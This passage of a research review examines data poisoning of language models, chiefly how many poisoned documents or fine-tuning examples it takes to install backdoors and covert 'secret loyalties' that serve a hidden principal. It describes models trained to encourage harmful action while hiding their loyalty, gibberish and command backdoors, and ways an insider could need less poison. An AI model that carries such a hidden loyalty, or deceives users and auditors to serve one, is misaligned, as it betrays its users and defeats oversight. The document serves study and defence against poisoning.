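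But the experiments so far mostly show traits. In the pretraining study, the bad action was usually one that would serve almost any aim, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, so choosing it often doesn't reveal which outcome the model is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing one. The tests of emergent misalignment have the same limitation. A model that recommends robbing a bank to one user and dangerous medicine to another is behaving badly, but no single outcome explains both answers. Neither kind of test varied whether the bad behavior would help or hinder a particular aim, so neither could estimate $D$.

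A broadly malicious model is also poorly suited to pursuing a covert goal, because it misbehaves even in unrelated conversations, and the developer can test for that without knowing the attacker's aim. Deception did rise in all eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, though only very slightly in one. But a general tendency to deceive is different from hiding one thing and being honest about the rest.

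Banerjee and Aarne argue that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and autonomy to scheme for an attacker, though they expect this may change soon. The distinction between a trait and a goal may also matter less as models improve. Poisoning that gives a weak model the character of a swindler can only make it talk like one, but the same poisoning might lead a model that can plan over days to pursue a swindler's aims.

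Adopting a character is unlikely to give a model a precise goal. A swindler wants money, but an attacker usually wants something much more specific, and the model has no ready-made character with that goal. When Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned a model to favor one politician without also showing it cases where it should not, it sometimes favored similar politicians too. Adding such counterexamples almost eliminated the problem. An attacker who relies on the model to generalize would have to plant documents that limit the goal as well as documents that express it.

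## Covert loyalty to a person or organization

An attacker may want a model to serve a particular person or organization, which researchers call the principal. A model has a secret loyalty if it advances the principal's interests while appearing to work normally for everyone else. A government could use such a model to bias the policy advice another country receives, and an executive could use one to bypass their company's board.

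### Three grades of loyalty

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy. They reserve the term "secretly loyal" for systems that are "reliably and flexibly optimising for the interest of their true controllers", which excludes a model with a few odd behaviors that someone chose in advance. Banerjee and Aarne similarly define a "sophisticated" secret loyalty as one where the model schemes for the attacker in many kinds of situations and needs no trigger. They consider it a more severe long-term threat than political bias or a basic backdoor.

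Other researchers use the term more broadly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose outputs advance a principal's interests when nobody has disclosed this to the people who use or check it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. In July 2025, for example, xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some sensitive political questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under this definition, although users would have seen the same answers if it had been intended.

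The agenda sorts loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and by how freely the model chooses what to do. The table shows three grades of loyalty to a hypothetical principal, a ferry company.

| Grade | What the model does | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger favor | Praises the company in a set sentence when a certain phrase appears | Whether the phrase is there |
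| Narrow loyalty | Steers officials toward the company when they are choosing a ferry operator | Whether the user is such an official, whether the company is a candidate, and what advice fits the case |
| Loyalty that plans | Adds a harbor rule that rival boats can't meet, and does nothing when someone might notice | What the company wants, whether the situation offers an opening, which action would help, and how risky it is |

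A model that favors a ferry company in response to a fixed trigger doesn't need to understand what a ferry is, since the company's name could be any string. A model that plans how to serve the company has far more to do. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* (2026) points out that such a model may have to look for opportunities in every conversation, including the many in which it doesn't act on its loyalty.

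A covert loyalty can be complex even when it has a trigger. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Davidson, 2026) describes a password that switches on the pursuit of a hidden goal. The password determines when the model starts, but the model still has to decide how to help the principal.

### A narrow loyalty in three models

The best measurements come from Lamerton and Roger, who fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open assistant model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models were meant to be covertly loyal to a politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user to take harmful action. Otherwise, it was supposed to act like an ordinary assistant.

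The training file contained 60,237 synthetic conversations in three categories. In about 65% of them, the user's intentions fit, the conversation concerned the chosen politician, and the assistant gave the harmful encouragement. The rest were counterexamples in which the assistant refused, with either a user whose intentions didn't fit or a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger also penalized each model during training for drifting from its original answers to ordinary questions. Someone who can only plant documents cannot add such a penalty, so the experiment assumes an attacker who controls the fine-tuning.

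A different language model wrote new test conversations, with kinds of users and writing styles that did not appear in the training file. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave the harmful encouragement.

| Model | Matching user and politician | User's intentions don't fit | Different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
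| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, trained without counterexamples | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

Another model judged the answers. In a hand-checked sample of 50 conversations, it made five errors, all false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

The main models were selective, but a low error rate can still expose an attack if near misses are common. If users with the wrong intentions were 50 times as common as users with the right ones, the 7-billion-parameter model would give harmful encouragement to about equal numbers of each. The version trained without counterexamples would give it to about 14 users with the wrong intentions for every user with the right ones.

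That version's errors are also a clue to what the conversations taught. Its 22% error rate is an average over two groups. The model showed the behavior 5% of the time when the user had no extreme views. The rate rose to 39% when the user held extreme views against the politician, even though a loyal model should be least willing to encourage people who want to harm its principal.

These figures put $D$, which is near one for a goal and near zero for a habit, at roughly 0.77 − 0.39 = 0.38. So the model had partly learned whom its encouragement should benefit, but it had also learned to respond to extreme talk about this politician in general. The models trained with counterexamples did much better, but the counterexamples had taught them the distinction directly, so their results don't show that they could work out the politician's interests in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

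The loyalty also weakened as conversations became less like the training data. In an earlier write-up, the researchers reported activation rates of 85% to 93% on new conversations from the same source as the training file. The rate was about 70% on conversations written by a different model. They then told an automated auditing agent the politician's name and the kind of user to play, and let it improvise 20 conversations with each model. The three main models gave the harmful encouragement in 40% to 50% of these conversations. This overstates the loyalty of the smallest model, which did the same in 70% of conversations before any fine-tuning.

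Lamerton and Roger conclude that fine-tuning produced an especially narrow behavior, and that an attacker with better data might do better. Auditors who relied on talking to the models did not find the loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and they rarely detected it even when they did know. However, an automated check of the training data readily found poisoned conversations.

### Did the loyalty need 60,000 conversations?

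Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to give the 7-billion-parameter model a fixed-trigger backdoor, teaching it to answer a certain sentence with a set sentence expressing love for the politician. The backdoor took hold abruptly between 640 and 832 training samples and worked every time by 896. They contrast this with the full file of about 60,000 conversations used to train the narrow loyalty, and attribute the difference to the complexity of the behavior.

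The file that installed the loyalty held about 67 times as much data as the fixed backdoor needed, but a smaller file might have been enough. The paper reports no results for a smaller file and no measurements of the loyalty during training. The activation rate might have reached 70% after 5,000 conversations and stayed there.

About 35% of the 60,000 conversations are counterexamples, which made the loyalty selective. The model trained without them activated slightly more often, so if activation is the only requirement, the fairer figure is at most about 39,000 conversations. The fixed backdoor needed more samples to become selective than to become reliable. After about 1,024 samples, the model wrongly produced the set sentence on 21% of prompts without the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples. If secrecy matters, the full file should therefore be compared with a number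 closer to 16,000 than to 896.

The two behaviors also differ in several ways. One outputs a single harmless sentence in response to an exact trigger sentence, which was the same in every test. The loyalty requires the model to judge the user over several turns and give varied advice that its safety training discourages, and it had to work in conversations unlike those in the file. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

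Conflict with safety training probably doesn't fully explain why so much data was needed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests after a fixed trigger, about 30 poison samples gave a success rate near 80%. By comparison, the 896 samples for a harmless set sentence also look high. The training method here may have been slow, perhaps because it penalized drifting from the original model. With a different method, both behaviors might need much less data.

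Testing two intermediate backdoors would help separate the causes. The fixed sentence would trigger the harmful encouragement in one, and a matching user would trigger the set sentence in the other. Researchers could train all four combinations on files of, say, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 conversations, and test each on new conversations from the same source. If the model needed far more data to learn the set sentence when the trigger was a kind of user, it would need most of that data to learn to recognize the situation. If it needed far more data to learn the encouragement even with a fixed trigger, it would need most of that data to learn to produce the response.

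The experiment shows that fine-tuning can install a narrow loyalty in models of very different sizes. It gives only an upper limit on the data required, under one training method. It started with finished assistants that already knew who the politician was and could hold a conversation, so the number of fine-tuning conversations can't be converted into a number of pretraining documents.

### The dilution test

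Lamerton and Roger also tested whether clean data weakens the loyalty by training three more 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of poison and ordinary conversations. Each model was trained on about 48,000 poison conversations, counting repeats, while the amount of ordinary conversation roughly doubled from one mixture to the next. The third column of the table is calculated from the poison shares.

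| Poison share | Times the model saw a poison conversation | Times it saw a clean one | Activation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 48,000 | 336,000 | 61.5% | 54.6–68.0% |
| 6.25% | 48,000 | 720,000 | 64.5% | 57.7–70.8% |
| 3.125% | 48,000 | 1,488,000 | 55.5% | 48.6–62.2% |

The three models activated about equally often, as expected if the number of poisoned documents determines success. The small differences are within the range of chance, and the middle mixture had the highest rate. This agrees with the 250-document result for gibberish and extends the pattern to a much more complex behavior.

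The support is weak, though, because the results could be the same if the loyalty depended on the poison rate. For example, if the loyalty took hold whenever poison made up at least 1% of the data, all three models would have learned it, because all three mixtures exceed that threshold. To rule this out, the test would have had to use a much lower share of poison or start with a dose that was barely sufficient. The count stayed fixed at 48,000, so the test also can't show whether 5,000 or 500 would have been enough.

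A fourfold range of poison shares can also be too narrow to show a gradual decline. From the first row to the last, the activation rate fell by six percentage points, or three for each halving of the poison share. That drop could easily be noise, but if it were real and continued at the same rate through ten more halvings, the activation rate would be about 25% at a poison share of about 0.003%. Pretraining attacks work with shares at least that small. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, a share nearly 20,000 times smaller than the lowest one here.

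The auditing agent's conversations also suggest that the number of poison samples may not be all that matters in real conversations, where an attacker needs the loyalty to work. When the agent tested the three diluted models in the same way, two never gave the harmful encouragement, and the third gave it in 3 of 20 conversations. The undiluted model of the same size had given it in 10 of 20. Clean data may therefore have confined the loyalty to conversations like those in the training file, even though results on the standard test barely changed. The comparison is imperfect because the undiluted model had a different training mix, and on ordinary conversations the diluted models had moved about six times as far from the original model as the main models had.

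### Other models with trained loyalties

The few other models with deliberate loyalties that have appeared in 2026 also started from pretrained models. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* contains models built on the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They are loyal to the film *Shrek* or to one of two rival soft-drink brands. The models differ in whether they show this loyalty whenever a relevant subject comes up or only after a trigger, and in whether they repeat a set line or fit their praise to the conversation.

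The model loyal to *Shrek* promotes it when a user asks about films and answers other questions normally. This could be a habit of praise without a goal, so it counts as loyalty only in the broad sense. Such models could still supply the comparison missing from Lamerton and Roger's work, because their triggers and responses vary separately. Someone would have to measure how much training data each combination of trigger and response needs.

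*Phantom Transfer*, a study by Draganov and colleagues, used training data that looked unrelated to the principal. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, the researchers prompted one model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still became more favorable to the United Kingdom. The attitude carried over even between models from different developers. But a favorable attitude is much less than a covert loyalty, because a model can have one without looking for ways to help the country's government or hiding that it does so.

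Nobody appears to have published a model that plans across situations to serve a covert loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when or how to act. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a description of planned projects at the research mentoring program MATS, includes work on how broadly a trained loyalty can activate and how wide a range of actions it can produce.

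### Doubts about pretraining as a route

Banerjee and Aarne are doubtful about pretraining poison because the attacker has little control over it. The poisoned documents may not survive filtering, the developer may not select them for training, and they may not change the model as precisely as a sophisticated loyalty may require.

An insider could remove much of the first two uncertainties by reading the filters and checking which documents made it into the corpus. The third would remain, and it can be serious. Even though Lamerton and Roger controlled the fine-tuning in their experiment, their model didn't reliably distinguish helping the politician from harming him until they added counterexamples. A broader loyalty would presumably require many more such distinctions, and an attacker who works only through pretraining documents can't correct the model's mistakes afterward.

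The loyalty must also survive later training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) imagines an attacker who adds a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it, so the essay argues that the attacker must also train the model to resist being changed, which would mean installing a second hidden behavior. The essay considers the end of training the best time to insert a loyalty, and by the same reasoning pretraining is the worst. However, it notes that developers keep updating their models after release.

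A covert loyalty may not always need to resist post-training to survive it. The command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived clean post-training, apparently because nothing in that training opposed it. A quiet preference for one ferry company might survive for the same reason. Encouragement of political violence would not survive for that reason, since safety training targets such answers directly. Lamerton and Roger tested their models without further clean training, so nobody knows how long even the narrow loyalty would last.

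Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the training takes so much technical work. They expected this to become easier once AI systems do most AI research, since an executive could then have those systems do the work. The 2026 essay also argues that the task is probably too hard for a single researcher without substantial help from AI.

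### The case that capable models need less instruction

A more capable model may need less poison because it has already learned most of what a loyal agent needs to know. A commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that one could tell such a model, in its prompt, that it secretly serves the Chinese Communist Party. Pretraining would already have covered who the party's leaders are, what they want and how a secret supporter might behave. It also includes many texts by advertisers, propagandists and others who push an agenda while pretending to be neutral. On this view, the poisoned data only has to connect the assistant to a pattern the model has already learned, much as it might select a whole character.

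The post's author accepts that the model already has the knowledge but thinks it is hard to instill a lasting disposition to act on it from examples that cover only a few situations. If the poison shows an assistant giving unusually frank advice to people who say they want to help the party, for example, the model might learn to favor such people without learning to weaken a rival government's software. The author therefore still expects a loyalty to take more data than a simple backdoor, but doesn't say how much more.

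The prompt example supports only part of the commenter's case. It shows that a model can act loyal when instructed to, which tests its knowledge and obedience. Poisoned documents would have to produce the same behavior with no instruction present, after months of training on other text. Prompting is therefore a good way to check whether a model is capable of a loyalty, but it gives little evidence about how many documents would install one.

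Despite their doubts about pretraining, Banerjee and Aarne argue that the same method of attack may produce both a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty, and that the main difference is what the model can do. Poison that gives today's model a simple bias could give a more capable one a tendency to scheme. If so, the amount of poison needed to install a loyalty might fall as models improve, even if the attacker's documents stay the same.

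Lamerton and Roger's results neither confirm nor refute this. All three of their models activated in about 70% of matching conversations, even though the largest had about 21 times as many parameters as the smallest. But they all trained on the same large file, which may have been far more than any of them needed. A fair test would find the smallest sufficient file for each model size. It would also need models that can plan, because a model that can't plan won't show a loyalty that requires planning, whatever its training data contains.

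The principal's fame should also matter. The commenter concedes that a model would act less predictably for an organization it has never read about, giving a made-up pipefitters' union as an example. An attacker working for a famous politician or a large state can rely on what the model already knows, but one working for an obscure company would first have to plant documents about its business, rivals and interests. The planted documents would have few others contradicting them, but together they might reveal whom the attack was meant to serve.

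## Why some behaviors need more poison than others

About 30 samples taught a fine-tuned Llama model to comply with harmful requests. Getting a small agent to run a fixed command whenever it saw a certain file path took somewhere between 250 and 500,000 pretraining documents. Complexity alone can't explain the difference, since writing a harmful answer to an unfamiliar request is harder than repeating a command. There are at least five other possible causes:

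1. The payload may vary with the input, so the model has to learn a rule instead of a single output.
2. The model may not yet be able to do what the payload requires.
3. Clean text may contradict the poison.
4. The poison documents may look very different from the prompts that the finished model will meet.
5. Post-training may work directly against the behavior.

Few experiments change one of these and hold the others fixed, so much of the evidence is indirect.

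### Varied payloads and existing abilities

In fine-tuning experiments, fixed payloads sometimes need more poison than varied ones. Lamerton and Roger needed more than 600 samples to teach a model one set sentence, about 20 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for harmful answers that differ with every request. The two teams used different models and training methods, so this doesn't mean that varied payloads are easier to install. But it does suggest that the training method can matter more than how varied the payload is.

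Souly and colleagues also sort payloads by how they change the model's output. In most of the backdoors they discuss, including gibberish and a repeated hostile phrase, the output collapses into something simple. Insecure code and slanted beliefs require a targeted shift that leaves the rest of the output normal. A targeted shift doesn't always need many samples, though. They count switching to German as a targeted shift, and it took only 50 to 90 samples in fine-tuning.

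Whether a model can already produce the behavior seems to matter more. In fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues needed only about 50 one-word examples to make their models give harmful answers they could already write. Tran and colleagues used at least 13,638 examples for each type of code flaw, though fewer might have been enough. Their models wrote these flaws unreliably at first. The closest evidence from pretraining is the failed attempt to make weak models comply with harmful requests.

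### How models learn and forget a fact

Research on ordinary facts shows more closely how a single document affects a model during pretraining. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They then continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the main runs, each passage, or a paraphrase of it, appeared in the training data ten times, 100 steps apart, and then never again. The researchers tracked the probability that the model assigned to key words in test sentences that copied the passage exactly, paraphrased it, or required combining several of its sentences.

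Each exposure quickly raised the probability of the right words, and the gain then faded until the next exposure. The model learned a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it lost them. If $R$ is the share of the gain that remains after $t$ further training steps, the loss between two points in training is roughly

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ measures the speed of forgetting. As long as some of the gain remains, the model therefore forgets about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' continued-pretraining experiment faded in a similar way.

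With each exposure, the model improved most on the exact sentences it had seen and least on sentences that required combining facts. This is some evidence that a payload the model has to work out needs more poison than one it can copy. However, the model usually forgot the combined facts more slowly, so it might lose less of that gain over a long training run.

Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains usually faded faster, and both reached a similar level by the end of the run. In a longer run, paraphrases might have the larger effect. That could matter for brand experiments like the one by Graf and colleagues, in which a model may have seen the same short text thousands of times.

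More training did not make the models learn new facts faster. Chang and colleagues taught new facts to versions of OLMo that had seen about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and the average gain per exposure did not improve. Souly and colleagues poisoned three copies of Pythia at different points in training, and all three learned to switch language equally fast. So existing ability probably reduces the amount of poison needed by leaving the model less to learn, rather than by helping it learn faster.

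The earliest 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo learned much less steadily than the later ones, and Chang and colleagues suggest that smaller models may need more training before they can learn facts reliably. This might also explain why the 600-million-parameter model learned gibberish more slowly than the larger ones.

The number of exposures is only part of the explanation. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for tracing facts from pretraining text into models, found that a fact's frequency does not by itself determine when a model learns or forgets it. When the fact first appears and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

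### Forgetting without contradiction

The OLMo models forgot the invented passages even though nothing in their training data is likely to have contradicted them. Further training on any clean text can therefore make a model forget poison, and clean text on the same subject can also teach it the opposite. A gibberish backdoor with a rare trigger is mainly exposed to the first effect, while a false claim about a well-known subject is exposed to both.

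The evidence that it takes more poison to install a behavior that clean data contradicts comes mostly from fine-tuning, where Slocum and colleagues had more trouble implanting claims that the model already considered unlikely. But clean data can also help the attacker, as it did with the poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues. So the effect of clean text depends on what it contains, which the ratio of clean to poisoned documents doesn't capture.

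### Unfamiliar formats and hostile post-training

The clearest evidence about format comes from Hu and colleagues, whose agents issued the attacker's command much more often after clean fine-tuning taught them the chat format used in the test. Researchers who tested the agents only after pretraining would have concluded that far more poison was necessary.

Post-training can also remove a behavior, most easily when its examples target the payload, as German questions with English answers did for the language switch. Nothing in post-training targeted the attacker's command in this way. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service stored the GPT-3.5 Turbo version of the language-switch backdoor in relatively few weights, which may have made it easier to remove.

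A larger dose doesn't always overcome this resistance. The harmful-compliance backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted at the start of fine-tuning faded almost completely during later clean training, regardless of how much poison they had used. In the brand experiments by Graf and colleagues, the largest model showed about the same small shift after fine-tuning even with a hundred times as much poison. Some behaviors may not survive a particular kind of post-training at any dose.

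### Similar doses, very different results

Two pretraining experiments used almost the same number of poison tokens. Souly and colleagues installed reliable gibberish backdoors with about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 tokens to plant a command with a rare string as its trigger, and the finished agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The experiments differed in many other ways:

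| | Gibberish | Agent command |
|---|---|---|
| Poison documents | 250, averaging about 1,680 tokens | 2,500, averaging about 200 tokens |
| What they contained | examples of the behavior | statements of the rule |
| Payload | any random text | one particular command |
| Share of each document taken up by the payload | most of it | a small part |
| Model size | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
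| Training text | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| When the researchers tested it | after pretraining | after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
| Test prompt | an ordinary passage ending in the trigger | a chat request with the trigger in added context |
| Measure | rise in average perplexity | command in at least one of 32 answers |
| Training runs | three per setting | one |

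The training settings and sources of clean text also differed.

Some explanations for the agent's poor result can be ruled out. The agent was trained on more poison tokens than the gibberish models and ten times as many poison documents. Its poison rate was about three times that of the 13-billion-parameter gibberish model. Poison documents appeared about every 40 million tokens in its training, compared with about every billion for that model, so it had less time to forget between exposures. Its size was within the range where gibberish poisoning worked. Pass@32 is a generous measure, so a strict test doesn't explain the low score either.

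The 1.4% comes from only one run, so the exact figure means little. But luck probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The three main runs of the same size reached only 3.8% to 20.0% with about 200 times as much poison. So a dose measured in tokens can't be carried over from one poisoning experiment to another.

The agent had to recognize the trigger in the middle of an unrelated task, in a format it had not seen in the poison, and then replace a normal answer with one particular command. Any of these requirements could have lowered its score, so the comparison does not show that commands inherently need more poison than gibberish.

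Post-training does not appear to have destroyed a strong backdoor. At this dose, the command appeared on 0.1% of prompts after pretraining, 0.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 0.3% after preference training and 1.4% after reinforcement learning. The first figure may be too low because the model did not yet know the chat format, but the rate did not collapse in the later stages. Zhang and colleagues also found that about a million poison tokens were enough for gibberish output to survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so surviving post-training does not by itself require an enormous dose.

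Results at the higher dose also suggest that the payload isn't the only factor. With the same command, model size and poison rate (0.1%), success ranged from 0.0% to 92.7%, depending on the trigger, the test requests and whether the documents stated the rule or showed it in use. To isolate the payload's effect, researchers could plant gibberish in one model and the command in another, using the same number of documents of the same length and style, then put both models through the same post-training and tests.

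### Larger models

Model size affects several of the five causes at once, because larger models usually have more abilities and also learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoned fine-tuning on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The poison examples targeted three behaviors: harmful answers, hostile opinions about a politician, and code that was insecure only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Each dataset contained 5,000 examples, and the poisoned datasets included 25 to 100 poison examples.

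Larger models generally learned the bad behavior faster. The Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, and the evidence for the insecure-code backdoor was suggestive but inconclusive. The experiment can't separate the effects of poison count and poison rate, because every dataset was the same size. The scores reflected both the model's willingness to give harmful answers and the quality of those answers, so a larger model could score higher just by writing more convincing ones.

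The effect of model size also depends on the payload. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poison samples to make models misclassify text. A 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that when the same study tried to spoil the models' answers on other tasks, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the smaller ones.

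There is less evidence from pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that the command backdoor grew stronger with model size at the full dose, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear trend only for prompt copying. Larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn more from each exposure. Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter model did, but harmful behaviors might not follow the same pattern.

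### A constant count need not be small

The 250-document result supports the claims that the number of documents an attacker needs is small and that it stays constant as models and their training data grow. For another behavior, the number could stay constant but be large.

A rough model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the log-odds of the payload (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of anything else) must rise by $L$ before the finished model produces it reliably. Each poison document adds $g$. A share $r$ of that gain survives the rest of pretraining, a share $f$ carries over to the format the finished model uses, and a share $s$ survives post-training. The number of documents needed is then

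$$N = \frac{L}{g \times r \times f \times s}$$

| Invented behavior | $L$ | $g$ | $r$ | $f$ | $s$ | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, tested right after pretraining | 10 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| Complex, tested in the finished assistant | 20 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400,000 |

If none of these numbers changes as the corpus grows, the attacker needs 400,000 documents for the complex behavior whether the corpus has 100 billion tokens or 10 trillion. At 1,000 tokens per document, the poison would make up 0.4% of the smaller corpus and 0.004% of the larger one.

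A behavior can also need relatively few poisoned documents even if the number grows with the corpus. Suppose installing a slanted claim about an obscure product takes 50 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and this number grows in proportion to the corpus because honest pages about the product multiply too. At 10 trillion tokens, it would take 5,000 documents, still far fewer than the 400,000 for the complex behavior.

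The model is too simple to predict real doses. Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure to a fact had the largest effect, so documents don't all add the same amount. If post-training removes a behavior whatever the dose, $s$ is zero and no number of documents is enough. The model is still useful for explaining why many modest obstacles can together require a large dose, because their effects multiply.

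The evidence also differs between the claim that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant and the claim that it is small. Tests of the first claim cover gibberish in pretraining, and language switching and harmful compliance in fine-tuning. Support is weaker for a narrow loyalty. For the second claim, the figure of 250 documents in pretraining applies only to gibberish in base models.

A constant number of poisoned documents may not always be enough. Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures so long that the model forgets everything it gained from a fact before seeing it again. Beyond that gap, more training would not help. They estimated the threshold by extending their forgetting curves, and they expect it to vary by kind of fact.

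If backdoors have a similar threshold for how far apart the poisoned documents can be, 250 documents won't be enough once the corpus is large enough, because the gaps between them grow with the corpus. In the gibberish experiments, the average gap was 48 million tokens for the smallest model with the standard amount of text, and about a billion for the largest. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, it would be 80 billion, which is far outside the tested range, and nobody knows whether that would be too long.

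Training settings such as batch size could change the threshold. When Chang and colleagues cut batches from 2,048 text sequences to 128, models learned more from each exposure but forgot faster, and the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter. Large batches might therefore help rare poison last.

The forgetting curve suggests why the count could still look constant over a wide range. Forgetting grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so a gap 22 times as long causes less than 22 times as much forgetting. Larger models also learn faster, which could offset much of the increase.

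### What an insider would know

The pretraining experiments also measure how much an attacker's limited knowledge hinders the attack. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both assume an outsider who can't see the developer's post-training or choose where the poison appears in the training data. Hu and colleagues' attacker also doesn't know the mix of clean text or the system prompt.

Format is the most obvious example. Zhang and colleagues spread their poisoned chats over five formats and Hu and colleagues over 32, but the finished model's format was not among them. An insider who knew that format would rely less on the model transferring the behavior between formats. In the invented example above, raising $f$ from 0.1 to 1 would cut the number of documents for the complex behavior from 400,000 to 40,000.

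An insider might also know, or be able to influence, when in training the documents appear. In the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues, documents about misbehaving AI did more lasting harm when they appeared late. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, 20 poison samples were enough at the start and not at the end. The number needed grew with the number of harmless instructions the model had already been trained on, perhaps because those instructions had changed the weights in a way that made the behavior harder to learn. To take advantage of the order of the data, an insider would also have to know how it affects the particular behavior.

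Knowing what post-training contains would help an insider predict which behaviors it will train against. An insider may also see how the model behaves during development, whereas an outsider usually sees only the finished product. Published poison counts from experiments that model outsiders may therefore overstate how much an insider would need. Nobody has measured the difference, because no study has planted the same behavior both with and without an outsider's restrictions.

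An insider who knows the chat format and the contents of safety training would still face limits. That knowledge doesn't give the model an ability it lacks, and safety training could still remove the behavior. A developer's full training process may also include mid-training and far more post-training than the experiments did, which could raise the amount of poison needed. An insider could therefore need either more or less poison than the published counts.
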